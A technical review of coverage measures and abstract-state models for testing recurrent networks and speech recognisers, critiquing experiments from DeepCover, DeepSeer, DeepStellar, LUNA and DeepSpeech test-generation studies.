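Golshanrad and Faghih choose the number of clusters with four scores. All four concern networks that give one label to a whole input, such as a digit or a spoken word, and all four look only at the final hidden state of each training input. Let $N$ be the number of training inputs, $L$ the set of labels, $F$ the set of clusters in which at least one training input ends, and $n_l(c)$ the number of training inputs that end in cluster $c$ and receive label $l$ from the network. Then

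$$\text{Purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c \in F} \max_{l \in L} n_l(c), \qquad \text{Richness} = \frac{N}{|F|}$$

$$\text{Goodness} = \text{Purity}^{10} \times \text{Richness}, \qquad \text{Scale} = \frac{|F|}{|L|}$$

Purity is high when inputs that end in the same cluster get the same label. Giving every input its own cluster would make purity perfect, so richness rewards models with fewer final clusters. Scale should be close to 1, with one final cluster per label. If it is below 1, at least two labels must share a cluster.

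The paper illustrates the scores with four small models of the same network, using seven inputs and two labels. The goodness values below follow from the formula.

| Model | Final clusters | Purity | Richness | Goodness | Scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 5/7 | 7/5 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 7/5 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 7/3 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 7/2 | 3.5 | 1 |

Models A and B have the same number of final clusters, but some of A's clusters mix labels, and raising purity to the tenth power cuts A's goodness to almost zero. Golshanrad and Faghih say that users can change the exponent. With an exponent of ten, halving the number of final clusters improves goodness unless purity falls by more than about 7%, for example from 97% to 90%.

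Richness grows with the number of training inputs, so goodness isn't comparable between datasets. In the 2024 results, a digit model with 49% purity has a goodness of 3.4, while a speech model with 99% purity has 1.2.

Purity measures agreement with the network's own predictions, not with the correct labels. If the network misclassifies a hundred 4s as 9s and they all end in the cluster for 9s, purity does not fall. This makes purity a reasonable measure of whether the clusters represent the network faithfully, but a perfectly pure cluster can still contain many misclassified inputs.

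These scores also pose a problem for coverage, because the ideal model under them has one final cluster for each label. The final cluster would then show only which label the network gave, and ten digit images with ten different answers would cover every final cluster. The scores favour a model that is easy to explain, but such a model may not distinguish a thorough test suite from a superficial one.

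### Six measures of where inputs end

The coverage measures in *DeepCover* also use only the last hidden state of each test, though three of them combine it with the predicted label. To see how the measures differ, suppose profiling finds three clusters. In cluster A, 90 training inputs end with the label "yes". In cluster B, nine end with "no" and one with "yes". Training inputs pass through cluster C but never end there. In a suite of three tests, one ends in A with the label "yes", one in A with "no", and one in C with "no".

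| Measure | What it counts | Score in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NewFSCov | Clusters where no training input ends but a test does, as a share of all clusters where no training input ends | 1/1 = 100% |
| OutFSCov | New states beyond the limit $r$ in which a test ends (a count) | 0 |
| BasicFSCov | Share of final clusters in which a test also ends | 1/2 = 50% |
| BasicLFSCov | Share of the label-and-cluster pairs from training that the tests repeat | 1/3 = 33% |
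| WeightedBasicLFSCov | The same, with each pair weighted by its number of training inputs | 90/100 = 90% |
| WeightedLFSCov | Sum of 1/(number of training inputs + 1) over all the tests' pairs | 1/91 + 1 + 1 = 2.01 |

The second test ends among 90 "yes" inputs but gets the label "no". BasicFSCov treats it like the first test. WeightedLFSCov gives it a full point because the pair never occurred in training, so the measure gives credit for behaviour that a tester might want to look at. But WeightedLFSCov has no upper limit, so it cannot be expressed as a percentage.

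NewFSCov is undefined when training inputs end in every cluster, because its denominator is then zero. Multiplying richness by the number of final clusters gives the number of training inputs. The published scores imply about 6,400 for speech, although the paper describes the collection as 65,000 recordings. With 6,400 inputs, training inputs end in all 25 clusters of one speech model and all 15 of the other, so NewFSCov is undefined for both.

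All six measures use only the last hidden state of a recording, which for a digit image is one of 28. Two recordings that end in the same cluster with the same label therefore count as identical, even if they pass through entirely different clusters on the way. The model also records transitions, which are one of the main reasons for treating a recurrent network as a state machine, but none of the six measures uses them.

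This matters less for a classifier, which computes its answer from the last hidden state. It would matter a great deal for DeepSpeech, which produces letter scores at every step and has no single label for a recording. Its final hidden state may reflect little more than the silence after the last word.

### The comparison with DeepStellar's grid

For the 2024 experiments, Golshanrad and Faghih trained an LSTM, a GRU and a simple recurrent network on MNIST digits, and an LSTM and a GRU on Mini Speech Commands, a set of one-second recordings of eight words such as "stop" and "left". All five networks reached more than 95% accuracy. For each network, they compared k-means with DeepStellar's grid and with a variant of that grid that replaces PCA with linear discriminant analysis (LDA). LDA finds the directions that best separate labelled groups, here the final hidden states grouped by predicted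 label. They used the scores above to choose the settings for all three methods.

Each entry in the table gives purity, number of abstract states, and goodness.

| Network | Grid after PCA | Grid after LDA | K-means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, LSTM | 76%; 655; 10.7 | 90%; 496; 183.6 | 93%; 25; 1,236.7 |
| MNIST, simple | 49%; 21; 3.4 | 81%; 54; 147.6 | 94%; 100; 489 |
| MNIST, GRU | 19%; 7; 0 | 78%; 61; 153 | 97%; 25; 2,267.6 |
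| Speech, LSTM | 99%; 187,660; 1.2 | 89%; 521; 16.5 | 93%; 25; 129 |
| Speech, GRU | 36%; 14; 0.05 | 99%; 1,324; 26.8 | 98%; 15; 337 |

K-means has the highest goodness every time, and it reaches high purity with very few states. The clearest example is the speech GRU, where 15 clusters reach 98% purity, compared with 99% for 1,324 grid cells.

The PCA grids look poorly tuned, though. The grid presented as best for the MNIST GRU has only seven cells, too few to separate ten digits, and its goodness is zero. A finer grid would very probably have done better, as the 655-cell grid for the LSTM suggests. At the other extreme, the PCA grid for the speech LSTM has 187,660 cells, so many that the cells where recordings end hold only 1.4 recordings each on average.

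Much of the gap may come from PCA rather than the grid. On the MNIST LSTM, replacing PCA with LDA raised purity from 76% to 90% with fewer cells. K-means added only three more percentage points, though it needed far fewer states. Running k-means on the same few principal components that the grid used would show how much the clustering itself contributes, but the paper doesn't include this comparison. According to one passage, *DeepCover* applies LDA before clustering, but the description of the method has no such step. If it did use LDA, the LDA grid is the fairer comparison.

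### What the Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests compare

To check whether the measures point to anything important, Golshanrad and Faghih built 1,000 test suites of 1,000 inputs for each measure. They rotated and zoomed the digits, and changed the speed and pitch of the recordings or added noise. For each suite, they calculated the network's accuracy on all inputs and on only those in the area that the measure covers, such as inputs that end in a new final cluster.

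The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares the two sets. It plots a curve for each set, showing the share of values at or below each level, and finds the largest vertical gap between the curves. Golshanrad and Faghih count a measure as effective if a gap that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. They also included the five *DeepStellar* measures, and tested every measure on both the grid models and the k-means models. With five networks and two kinds of model, each measure had ten tests.

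| Measure | Significant results out of 10 |
| --- | --- |
| NewFSCov | 10 |
| BasicLFSCov | 10 |
| WeightedBasicLFSCov | 10 |
| Basic transition coverage | 10 |
| Weighted transition coverage | 10 |
| OutFSCov | 9 |
| Boundary coverage | 9 |
| BasicFSCov | 6 |
| Basic state coverage | 5 |
| WeightedLFSCov | 4 |
| Weighted state coverage | 2 |

The paper's text lists BasicFSCov among the consistent measures, but its tables show four failures. Both of DeepStellar's transition measures did as well as the best new measures, while its basic and weighted state measures did poorly. Taken at face value, these results suggest that measures that include either the path or the label work better than measures that only count states.

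However, the test has a flaw that could produce many of these results by itself. Accuracy varies more on a small group of inputs than on a large one. Suppose the network is right 90% of the time everywhere, and 50 inputs from each suite fall in the covered area. Accuracy would then have a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points on the full suites and about 4.2 on the groups of 50. The two curves would differ by as much as 0.31, and with 1,000 suites a gap of about 0.06 is enough for significance, so a measure that picked 50 inputs at random would pass the test.

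This could also explain some of the failures. Nearly every input visits some familiar state, so the area for basic state coverage may include almost the whole suite, and the two sets of accuracies would be nearly the same. A simple control would draw a random group of the same size from each suite and check whether the measure's group differs from the random one.

Even a real difference in accuracy can be in either direction. The network is probably more accurate than average on inputs that repeat a familiar pair of label and cluster, and less accurate on those that end in new places. Both count as a pass in the table, although a tester looking for errors would want the second kind. The tests also don't use the coverage scores themselves, so they don't show whether a suite with higher coverage contains more errors than one with lower coverage.

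### Predicting errors from the trace

The same model can also flag inputs that the network is likely to get wrong. Golshanrad and Faghih describe each trace by six numbers and train a decision tree on generated tests for which they know whether the network was right. The most useful number is the final state share rate. Of the training inputs that end in the same cluster as the test, it is the fraction that got the same label. In the invented example, a test that ends in cluster B with the label "yes" has a share rate of 1/10, which suggests the network may be wrong, while one that ends there with the label "no" has a share rate of 9/10.

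In 2024, trees that used the k-means models had AUROC values from 0.87 to 0.93, compared with 0.79 to 0.87 for trees that used the grid models. K-means did better on all five networks. Part of the difference may be because some grids were poorly tuned, since a seven-cell model gives the tree little information.

| Feature | Importance in the tree |
| --- | --- |
| Final state share rate | 0.777 |
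| Number of training inputs with the same final cluster and label | 0.134 |
| New transitions | 0.050 |
| Average transition probability | 0.019 |
| New states | 0.013 |
| Probability of the whole trace | 0.006 |

The first two features describe only where the trace ends, and they account for 91% of the total. This gives some support to measures based on final states, at least for classifiers. The tree also may not need the finite model, because the share rate is low when an input ends where the network gives mixed answers, and the network's own output probabilities would often be less decisive there too. The paper doesn't compare its trees with a simple threshold on those probabilities.

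### Gaussian mixtures in DeepSeer

*DeepSeer* (2023) clusters hidden states with a Gaussian mixture, which models them as coming from several bell-shaped distributions, each with its own centre, width and tilt. It assigns each state to the distribution most likely to have produced it. K-means works best on round clusters of similar size, while a Gaussian mixture can also fit long, slanting ones.

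Wang, Huang and colleagues, who built the tool, use 40 clusters instead of a grid and give two reasons. A test state can fall outside every interval of a grid, and the number of cells grows as $m^k$. They keep 20 principal components, so even two intervals for each would make more than a million cells.

The first reason is less persuasive for coverage. A debugging tool has to place every state somewhere on its diagram, but a tester wants to know when a state is unlike those seen before. A mixture could identify such states if the tester treated any state with a very low probability under every component as new.

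In 2023, Wang and colleagues checked the model by measuring how often it gives the same label as the network. On test data, the two agreed on 99.88% of comments in a toxicity task, 97.04% of questions from the website Quora, and 85.59% of news articles with four possible topics. About 92% of the training comments in the toxicity task belonged to one class, so a model that always chose that class would agree with the network most of the time. The news result may be more substantial, since there are four topics to choose from. Like purity, all three figures measure agreement with the network, not correctness.

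### Keeping some of the path

In *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) use clusters as letters instead of states. They rewrite each trace as a string of cluster numbers, then learn a probabilistic automaton from the strings. In one example, removing common words from a film review leaves "film rival live fine little amuse-bouche keep appetite whetted". With two clusters, the network is in cluster 1 for the first three words and in cluster 0 from "fine" onwards. The automaton gives the review an 84.6% chance of being positive, in agreement with the network.

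To build the automaton, Dong and colleagues arrange all the strings in a tree where each node stands for a prefix. They then merge two nodes if both prefixes end in the same cluster and have similar continuations. A cluster can therefore become several states if what happens next depends on how the network got there. A plain Markov chain can't make this distinction because its transition probabilities depend only on the current cell. Transition coverage on such an automaton could distinguish some paths that look the same on a grid.

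The published settings seem to make this unlikely. The rule merges two nodes if the probabilities of their continuations differ by less than an allowed gap, which depends on how many training texts pass through each node. As printed, the allowed gap exceeds 1 whenever either node has between 2 and about 3,000 texts, but two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. Many of the extra states may therefore come from rare strings rather than real differences in behaviour.

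The automata still matched the networks well. In 2019 they gave the same label as the networks on about 96% of IMDB film reviews, compared with 62% for an earlier clustering method that kept only the most frequent transitions.

### Grid and clusters on language models

*LUNA* (2023) offers the broadest comparison of grids, k-means and Gaussian mixtures, but on transformers, not recurrent networks. Song, Xie and colleagues built abstract models of three language models, Alpaca-7b, Llama2-7b and CodeLlama-13b-Instruct, using 180 combinations of settings. They used these abstract models to detect text in an unusual style, adversarial text, and false or faulty answers.

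Neither grids nor clustering was better overall. On adversarial text, the five best settings for both language models tested were all grids, and the highest AUROC was 0.83 for Alpaca and 0.80 for Llama2. On the code-writing problems of HumanEval, the five best settings were all clusterings, and the highest AUROC was 0.90. On several other tasks, the best grid and the best clustering tied to two decimal places. These are results from the best of many settings, and the averages were much lower, between 0.55 and 0.70.

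Song and colleagues suggest that the grid better imitates how a model moves between states, because it did well on the tasks where they scored transitions. If that carried over to recurrent networks, it would be a reason to prefer a grid for transition coverage. But the comparison changed more than the method of dividing up the states. The grids used 3 to 10 principal components and had up to 15¹⁰ (about 577 billion) possible cells, while the clusterings used 512 to 2,048 components and had 200 to 600 abstract states.

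*LUNA* also reports a "coverage" score, but it rates the abstract model, not a test suite. The score depends on how many states and transitions in the test data are not already in the model, and fewer is better. Clusterings usually scored well, partly because few states or transitions can be new when the model has only a few hundred large clusters. A tester looking for new behaviour may prefer a model that scores worse.

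### Choosing the number of clusters

The number of clusters, like the intervals of a grid, needs some justification. *DeepCover* adjusts the number until its four scores are acceptable, but sets no exact threshold for most of them. *DeepSeer* stops at 40 because agreement with the network was lower with fewer clusters and hardly improved with more, and because people have to read the diagram. Dong and colleagues start with two clusters and add one at a time until the automaton reaches a level of agreement set by the user, such as 90%.

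A target is the clearest of the three rules, but it doesn't always lead to a small model. On IMDB reviews, the automaton had 5 states with two clusters, 46 with four or six, 567 with eight and 1,505 with ten, and its agreement with the network sometimes fell as the number of clusters grew. Better agreement also doesn't guarantee a more useful model. When Dong and colleagues used their automata to detect adversarial reviews, they found no clear correspondence between agreement and detection.

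All three rules measure how well the model reproduces the network's labels, and a few dozen clusters are often enough for that. Coverage also needs enough clusters for different test suites to get different scores. A tester could start with the smallest number of clusters that gives acceptable agreement, then measure the coverage of several ordinary suites of equal size. If they all reach nearly every cluster, the model is too coarse to compare them, and the tester should add clusters even though agreement no longer improves.

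## Coverage-guided testing of speech recognisers

A coverage measure can guide the search for new tests as well as score existing ones. In 2018, Du and colleagues used one to search for new tests of DeepSpeech 0.3.0. Their program altered recordings and kept the altered versions that took the network to new abstract states.

### The recogniser and the part under observation

DeepSpeech turns sound into text in three stages. It first converts each slice of the recording into numbers, typically mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which summarise how strong the sound is at different pitches. A neural network built around an LSTM then scores the possible letters for each slice. Finally, a separate language model corrects the network's spelling using statistics on which words tend to follow one another.

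A training method called connectionist temporal classification (CTC) lets the network learn from recordings and their transcripts without anyone marking where each letter begins and ends. The network outputs a letter or a blank for each slice of audio, and software then merges repeated letters and drops the blanks. Both "sscc-iieen-ccee" and "s-c-i-e-n-c-e" become "science", so two recordings can take the network through quite different states and still give the same word.

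The abstract model covers only the LSTM's hidden state, so state coverage does not measure later stages of the pipeline, including the language model's corrections. If the network spells "science" as "sience", the language model may correct it, and the unusual states then leave no error in the transcript. The language model may also introduce an error by replacing a rare surname that the network spelled correctly with a common word.

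A tester could separate the two kinds of error by scoring each transcript before and after the language model corrects it. Du and colleagues refer to the error rate of "the transcripts from RNN" without making clear whether they measured it before or after this correction.

### The test-generation loop

The program keeps a queue of recordings, which at first contains only the original ones, called seeds. It then repeats these steps until time runs out:

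1. Pick a recording from the queue.
2. Pick a transformation that the recording may still undergo, with a random setting such as the amount of noise. If none is left, go back to step 1.
3. Apply the transformation and run the result through the recogniser.
4. If the word or character error rate exceeds a threshold, store the new recording as a failed test.
5. Otherwise, add the new recording to the queue if it increases coverage, and discard it if it doesn't.

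Suppose the seed is "this book is about science" and the threshold is a WER of 10%. The program lowers the volume. The transcript stays correct, but the trace enters two abstract states that nothing in the queue has visited, so the program adds the quieter recording to the queue. It later picks that recording and adds noise, and the transcript becomes "this book is about silence". The WER is 20%, so this version is a failed test. The program picks the quieter recording again and speeds it up. The transcript is correct but the trace enters no new state, so the program discards this version.

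Only step 5 of the loop uses the abstract model. It is based on the idea that a recording that has already increased coverage is a good starting point for further changes.

As printed, the algorithm never adds failed tests to the queue, and it counts coverage only over the queue. It therefore doesn't check whether a failure is new, and can store many failures that visit the same states. It is also unclear whether the published coverage scores include the states that failed tests reached.

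### Altering a recording without changing its words

The transformations imitate variations that a recogniser would encounter in use, such as a fast speaker or a noisy room. Du and colleagues sort the transformations into four groups.

| Group | Transformation | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volume | Change volume | Makes the whole recording louder or quieter |
| Volume | Low-pass filter | Weakens sounds above a random pitch |
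| Volume | High-pass filter | Weakens sounds below a random pitch |
| Speed | Change speed | Speeds the recording up or slows it down |
| Speed | Pitch shift | Raises or lowers the pitch |
| Clearness | Add white noise | Adds a steady hiss |
| Clearness | Extract harmonic | Presumably keeps the tonal part of the sound |
| Unaffected | Trim | Removes silence at the beginning and end |
| Unaffected | Dynamic range compression | Brings loud and quiet sounds closer together |

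The paper refers to eight transformations and describes eight in a table, but its text includes a ninth, harmonic extraction, which the experiments may not have used.

The loop can produce thousands of recordings, too many for people to check by ear, so Du and colleagues keep each change mild and allow at most one change each to volume, speed and clearness. Without the limit on the number of changes, small changes could add up. Halving the amplitude once might be harmless, but halving it three times would leave only an eighth of it.

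The rule limits repeated changes within a group, but changes from different groups can also add up. For example, halving the amplitude of speech lowers its level by 6 decibels. If the program then adds noise of a fixed strength, the signal-to-noise ratio is 6 decibels lower than at full volume. Each change might be acceptable alone, while the combination makes the speech hard to understand. Du and colleagues acknowledge that some failures may be false positives, especially when the original recording is unclear, and they checked by hand that the 100 seeds were of high quality. They don't report a listening test of the generated recordings or give the permitted settings.

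Other researchers have dealt with this problem differently. *AequeVox* (2021), which tests whether recognisers serve different groups of speakers equally well, also examines whether people can still understand the altered speech. Yang, Shi and colleagues describe another method, CrossASR, in *Prioritizing Speech Test Cases* (2023). It generates speech from text and counts a failure only if the recogniser under test transcribes the speech wrongly and at least one other recogniser transcribes it correctly. The correct transcription is some evidence that the words are intelligible, but the method misses any fault that all the recognisers share.

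The alter-once rule also keeps the search short. A recording can undergo at most five changes, one each to volume, speed and clearness plus the two in the last group. Once the program has changed all three properties, it can no longer even trim the recording. The nine transformations allow 143 combinations per seed, ignoring order and settings. Coverage guidance for ordinary programs often builds on earlier discoveries over many rounds, but here it has at most five.

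### Twelve hours on DeepSpeech 0.3.0

For the experiment, Du and colleagues used their four three-component grids, built from the 20% profile of the training data. They started from 100 seeds, ran the program for 12 hours, and measured BSCov on each grid. The last two columns below are derived from their figures.

| Grid | Seen states | BSCov of seeds | BSCov after 12 hours | Relative gain | Gain in percentage points | Share of missed states reached |
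| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3,10) | 553 | 26.1% | 43.2% | 65.5% | 17.1 | 23% |
| (3,20) | 3,291 | 20.1% | 40.5% | 101.5% | 20.4 | 26% |
| (3,50) | 40,589 | 12.3% | 36.2% | 194.3% | 23.9 | 27% |
| (3,100) | 263,106 | 5.5% | 28.4% | 416.4% | 22.9 | 24% |

On each of the four grids, the run reached about a quarter of the states that the seeds had missed, so by that measure the method did about equally well on all of them. Du and colleagues emphasise the relative gains and conclude that the method is more effective on finer grids, but the relative gain rises mainly because the starting score falls. In percentage points, the gains lie between 17 and 24, and the largest is at (3,50), which is not the finest grid.

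The final score at (3,10) is rather low. After 12 hours, about 314 of the 553 states remained unvisited, even though this was the coarsest grid and every state had occurred in training. This may be because altered recordings keep the speaker and words of their seed, while the training data also included telephone conversations. Some of the missing states may need different speech, and a few new recordings could provide it more easily than another 12 hours of alterations.

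The experiment's main weakness is its lack of an unguided baseline. More audio nearly always covers more states, so coverage would have risen even if the program had kept altered recordings at random. Measuring the effect of guidance would require running the same program for the same time with step 5 replaced by a random choice. Du and colleagues did not do this for speech and don't report repeating the run.

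Du and colleagues' 2019 data suggest how much coverage can change without guidance. They added 1,100 randomly altered versions of their 100 test recordings for DeepSpeech 0.1.1 to the original set and measured coverage again.

| Grid | BSCov of 100 originals | With 1,100 altered versions | Relative gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3,10) | 67.9% | 74.5% | 10% |
| (6,10) | 13.7% | 26.0% | 90% |
| (6,20) | 1.7% | 7.2% | 324% |

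Here too the relative gain grows as the grid gets finer, even without guidance. A gain of several hundred percent on a fine grid is therefore weak evidence that guidance helped. Comparing these figures with those of 2018 doesn't show whether it did, because the network and the number of tests differ.

Guidance may have had little effect with the finest grid. The seeds left 94.5% of the states at (3,100) unvisited, and 71.6% were still unvisited at the end. Almost any altered recording would enter at least one unvisited state, so step 5 would keep nearly everything that passed the error check, and the program would behave much like random testing. A coarse grid is more selective because a recording is less likely to add coverage.

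If the program had relied only on BSCov, it would also have discarded correctly transcribed recordings whose only novelty was taking the network through familiar states in a new order or into a corner case.

### State differences and word errors

Higher coverage is useful to a tester only if it helps to find errors. Du and colleagues looked for a connection by making 10,000 altered versions of 100 perfectly transcribed recordings and plotting each version's word error rate against its state similarity to the original. Versions with more word errors tended to have lower state similarity. They described this as a strong correlation that was more obvious on finer grids, but gave no correlation coefficient.

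In 2019, Du and colleagues published rank correlations for state similarity in the same network. The correlations are only moderate on grids with three components, and they are no stronger on grids finer than (3,10).

Even a strong correlation would not be enough, because an altered input can differ from its original without adding coverage. Suppose one seed visits abstract states 1 to 4 and another visits states 5 to 8. If an altered version of the first visits only states 5 to 8, it has no states in common with its original, but the suite already covers all of them. It would appear as very different in the 2018 plot, yet step 5 of the loop would discard it. A more direct test would compare suites of equal size and check whether those with higher coverage contain more errors.

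The second piece of evidence is that the recordings the loop generated had a higher average WER on finer grids. Du and colleagues concluded that a finer model captures more erroneous behaviour. A simpler explanation is that recordings from a fine grid are more distorted on average, which alone leads to more word errors. A fine grid lets nearly every altered recording into the queue, so later rounds often start from audio that already has one or two changes, while a coarse grid rejects more altered recordings, so more rounds start from a clean seed.

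To rule this out, one could compare only recordings with the same transformations at the same strength. If the fine grid still produced a higher WER, the difference would be due to its guidance.

An average WER also doesn't measure how many failures the program found. Du and colleagues publish neither that number nor the threshold for a failure, so readers can't work out how many failed tests the program produced in 12 hours or compare the total with another tool's.

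### Later tools for testing recognisers

Guided test generation for speech networks did not continue in 2019. In the main paper, Du and colleagues measured the coverage of speech networks but generated guided tests only for the two networks that classify digits. In the companion paper, they mentioned ways of altering audio but again reported guided tests only on digits.

*RNN-Test* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2019), the nearest follow-up on speech, also tested DeepSpeech 0.1.1. It introduces two coverage measures. Hidden state coverage counts a number in the hidden state as covered when it is the largest in its vector. Cell state coverage divides the range of an LSTM's cell values into five sections and measures the share of values in each. The program calculates how to change the audio so that uncovered values come closer to being covered, rather than choosing from a list of alterations.

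Guo and colleagues altered 20 recordings and counted how often the result made the transcript worse.

| Method | Success rate on DeepSpeech 0.1.1 |
| --- | --- |
| Random noise | 41% |
| Neuron coverage alone | 10% |
| Hidden state coverage alone | 40% |
| Cell state coverage alone | 55% |
| FGSM-style attack, no coverage | 90% |
| FGSM-style attack with either state coverage measure | 90% |
| RNN-Test's own attack with either state coverage measure | 100% |

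State coverage did much better than neuron coverage, but hidden state coverage did no better than random noise. Cell state coverage beat random noise by about three recordings out of 20, which is too few to be sure of a difference. Adding either measure to an FGSM-style attack left the success rate unchanged. The high success rates came from attacks that searched directly for harmful changes. Guo and colleagues also found that higher coverage on DeepSpeech did not indicate a higher success rate or word error rate.

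This is the most informative comparison for speech because it includes the random baseline that the 2018 experiment lacked. However, it does not directly test abstract-state coverage, because Guo and colleagues did not run DeepStellar on DeepSpeech, citing incompatible software. The sample of 20 recordings is also small.

Other tools for testing recognisers guide the search without abstract states. Ji, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *ASRTest*, also transform recordings and look for changed transcripts, but they use Gini impurity as the guide. This measures how undecided a network is between possible outputs:

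$$\text{Gini} = 1 - \sum_j p_j^2$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of output $j$. If the network gives two letters probabilities of 0.5 each, the impurity is 0.5. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the impurity is 0.18. An undecided network is probably close to a mistake, so the measure has a more direct connection to errors than a visit to a new cell does. It also needs no profiling and no recurrent layer. Ji and colleagues tested four recognisers, and retraining on the generated recordings improved recognition by 19.1% on average.

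Yang and colleagues built PROPHET, a tool that ranks tests without running the recogniser. It predicts from a text which words a recogniser will get wrong, so testers can decide which sentences to record first. They rule out neuron coverage and similar measures for this task because these need both the audio and a run of the recogniser. Abstract-state coverage has the same requirement. In their 2023 evaluation, with equal amounts of audio, PROPHET's choices revealed 12.63% more word errors on average than the next best method's.

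Commercial services are also hard to test with coverage measures based on hidden states, because a tester usually can't see those states. Only the company that runs the service, or someone testing an open model, can use such measures. *SR-MT* tests the speech services of iFLYTEK, Baidu and Google from outside, by adding noise or changing speed and tone. On average, the services got 13.5% of words wrong when the speech was only 10 decibels louder than the noise.

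### DeepSpeech and recurrent layers today

VentureBeat's *Mozilla winds down DeepSpeech development, announces grant program* reported the plan to stop developing DeepSpeech about four years after the project's launch in 2017. Mozilla's *Project DeepSpeech* page now lists the project as discontinued, and the code has been read-only since 19 June 2025. The releases remain on the site, so someone could still repeat the 2018 experiment. Development of Coqui STT, which grew out of DeepSpeech, has also stopped. In its notice, Coqui refers to a shift towards newer models such as Whisper, OpenAI's transformer-based recogniser.

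Most leading recognisers now have no recurrent network at their core. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared 86 systems on 12 datasets. The systems with the lowest average word error rate pair a Conformer encoder, which turns sound into vectors, with a transformer decoder, which turns the vectors into text. A Conformer uses attention to relate each slice of the recording to others throughout it, and convolution to combine neighbouring slices. Neither passes a hidden state from one slice to the next.

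*Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which covers more than 1,600 languages, follows the same trend. One version adds a single linear layer to a wav2vec 2.0 encoder and trains the whole model with CTC. The other adds a transformer decoder. Neither version has a recurrent layer, since the encoder uses convolution and attention. CTC has therefore remained in use as recognisers have moved away from the recurrent networks that DeepSpeech used it with. *Self-Speculative Decoding for LLM-based ASR with CTC Encoder Drafts* (2026) describes an even newer design, in which a CTC encoder drafts text for a large language model.

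Some transducers still use recurrent layers. A transducer is a type of recogniser with a small prediction network, often an LSTM, that takes as input the text produced so far. Srivastav and colleagues found that token-and-duration transducers, a recent variety, were among the faster systems, which makes them suitable for long recordings.

The loop and the audio transformations from 2018 would work on any of these recognisers, since they need only a recording and a transcript. The coverage check in step 5 is harder to transfer. A tester could build abstract states from the LSTM in a transducer, but its hidden state depends on the text so far and not directly on the sound. An altered recording that produced the same text would take the LSTM through the same states and add no coverage, however different it sounded.

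## Whether higher coverage finds more faults

The case for abstract-state coverage rests on the claims that faulty inputs raise coverage, that a search guided by coverage finds more faults than a search without it, and that a test suite with higher coverage is a better suite. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true while another is false. For example, even if faulty inputs always reach new states, a rise in coverage is no sign of a fault if most harmless inputs reach new states too.

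### Adding faulty inputs to a suite

In the 2019 experiment on DeepSpeech 0.1.1, Du and colleagues added 1,100 mildly altered recordings to 100 originals. They also tried adding the 1,100 adversarial recordings from their detection experiment, which the network transcribes as commands. The two groups are the same size, so a difference between them is unlikely to come just from having more audio.

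| Grid | Measure | 100 originals | With 1,100 altered | With 1,100 adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3,10) | BSCov | 67.9% | 74.5% | 74.1% |
| (3,10) | BTCov | 23.5% | 37.9% | 44.0% |
| (3,10) | WTCov | 95.5% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| (6,10) | BSCov | 13.7% | 26.0% | 35.4% |
| (6,10) | BTCov | 0.8% | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| (6,10) | WTCov | 29.6% | 49.4% | 53.0% |
| (6,20) | BSCov | 1.7% | 7.2% | 13.9% |
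| (6,20) | BTCov | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| (6,20) | WTCov | 5.1% | 9.1% | 6.2% |

At (3,10), BSCov doesn't distinguish the two groups. At (6,10), the adversarial recordings score clearly higher, and at (6,20), which group scores higher depends on the measure. With WSCov included, the adversarial recordings scored higher in seven of the 12 comparisons and the altered ones in three, with two ties. Du and colleagues conclude that all their measures are sensitive to erroneous behaviour, which seems too strong for these results.

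Where the adversarial recordings do reach higher coverage, the reason may be that they change the transcript more. A recording that makes the network output a different command probably takes it along a path similar to the one it would follow if someone had spoken that command. Du and colleagues suggest that the larger word error rate explains the higher coverage. If so, coverage rises when the output changes, whether or not the new output is wrong.

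A better control would be 1,100 ordinary recordings of other sentences. The 100 originals covered 1.7% of the states at (6,20), so 1,200 ordinary recordings could cover up to about 20% if the states they covered overlapped little. The suite with the adversarial recordings reached 13.9%, so it's quite possible that correctly transcribed speech would have covered as much.

The (6,20) figures also suggest that transitions not seen in profiling, which none of the 2019 measures counts, may separate the adversarial recordings from the altered ones better than any of the published scores. The suite with the adversarial recordings visited about 191,000 states seen in profiling, and the network must enter each one by at least one transition, unless a recording starts there. But a BTCov of 0.4% corresponds to only about 92,000 seen transitions, so even after allowing for rounding, at least 85,000 of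 the suite's transitions were new. The altered recordings visited about 99,000 states with roughly the same number of seen transitions, so their figures don't imply many new ones.

The experiment on digits has no such control. Du and colleagues added 10,000 adversarial images to 100 originals, and BSCov on MNIST-LSTM rose from 54.6% to 81.8% at (3,10), while BTCov went from 15.1% to 60.3%. They left out the 10,000 mildly altered images because the network classified all of them correctly, but those images would have been a good control for that very reason. In a separate 2019 experiment, six hours of random alterations to the same kind of originals gave a BSCov of 86.2% and a BTCov of 73.9%. Random testing may have produced far more images, so the comparison isn't equal, but it shows that large gains in coverage don't require a suite of adversarial images.

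Boundary coverage changed little in either experiment. For inputs within three steps of a seen state, the largest rise was 0.2 percentage points for speech and 1.5 for digits. The speech rise may still represent a lot of new behaviour. The (6,20) grid has 64 million cells, and the region near the seen states probably contains millions of them, so 0.2 points would be thousands of new cells, though Du and colleagues don't publish the counts.

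*Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) offers a better-controlled test, though of different measures, using testRNN, a tool for testing LSTMs. In a version revised in 2021, the team trained one normal digit network and one with a backdoor. A backdoor is created by tampering with the training so that a small mark on an image triggers a label of the attacker's choice. For each of three digits, the team measured the coverage of the training images and then added either clean test images or marked ones.

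On the network with the backdoor, clean images added no coverage. Marked images raised step-wise coverage, which counts steps where the network's memory changes sharply, from 18% to 25% for the digit 0 and from 18% to 21% for 6 and 9. On the normal network, marked images added no more than clean ones, so the mark alone did not cause the rises. The percentages fit a total of 28 conditions, so each rise amounts to only one or two conditions. The rises may also show only that the network responded to a marked 0 much as it responds to the attacker's chosen digit, because the marked 0s were compared only with training images of 0.

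### Six hours of guided generation on digits

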